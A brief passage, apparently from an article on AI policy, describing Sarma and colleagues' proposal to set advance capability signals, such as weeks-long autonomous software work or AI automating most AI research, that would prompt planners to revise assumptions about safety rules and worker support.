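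Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would make planners change their assumptions. Their examples include an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for its own research is well below that, though it may not measure the same thing. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and productivity. Planners can use these signals without deciding whether a system is AGI, though the prospect of AGI led Sarma and colleagues to look for them.
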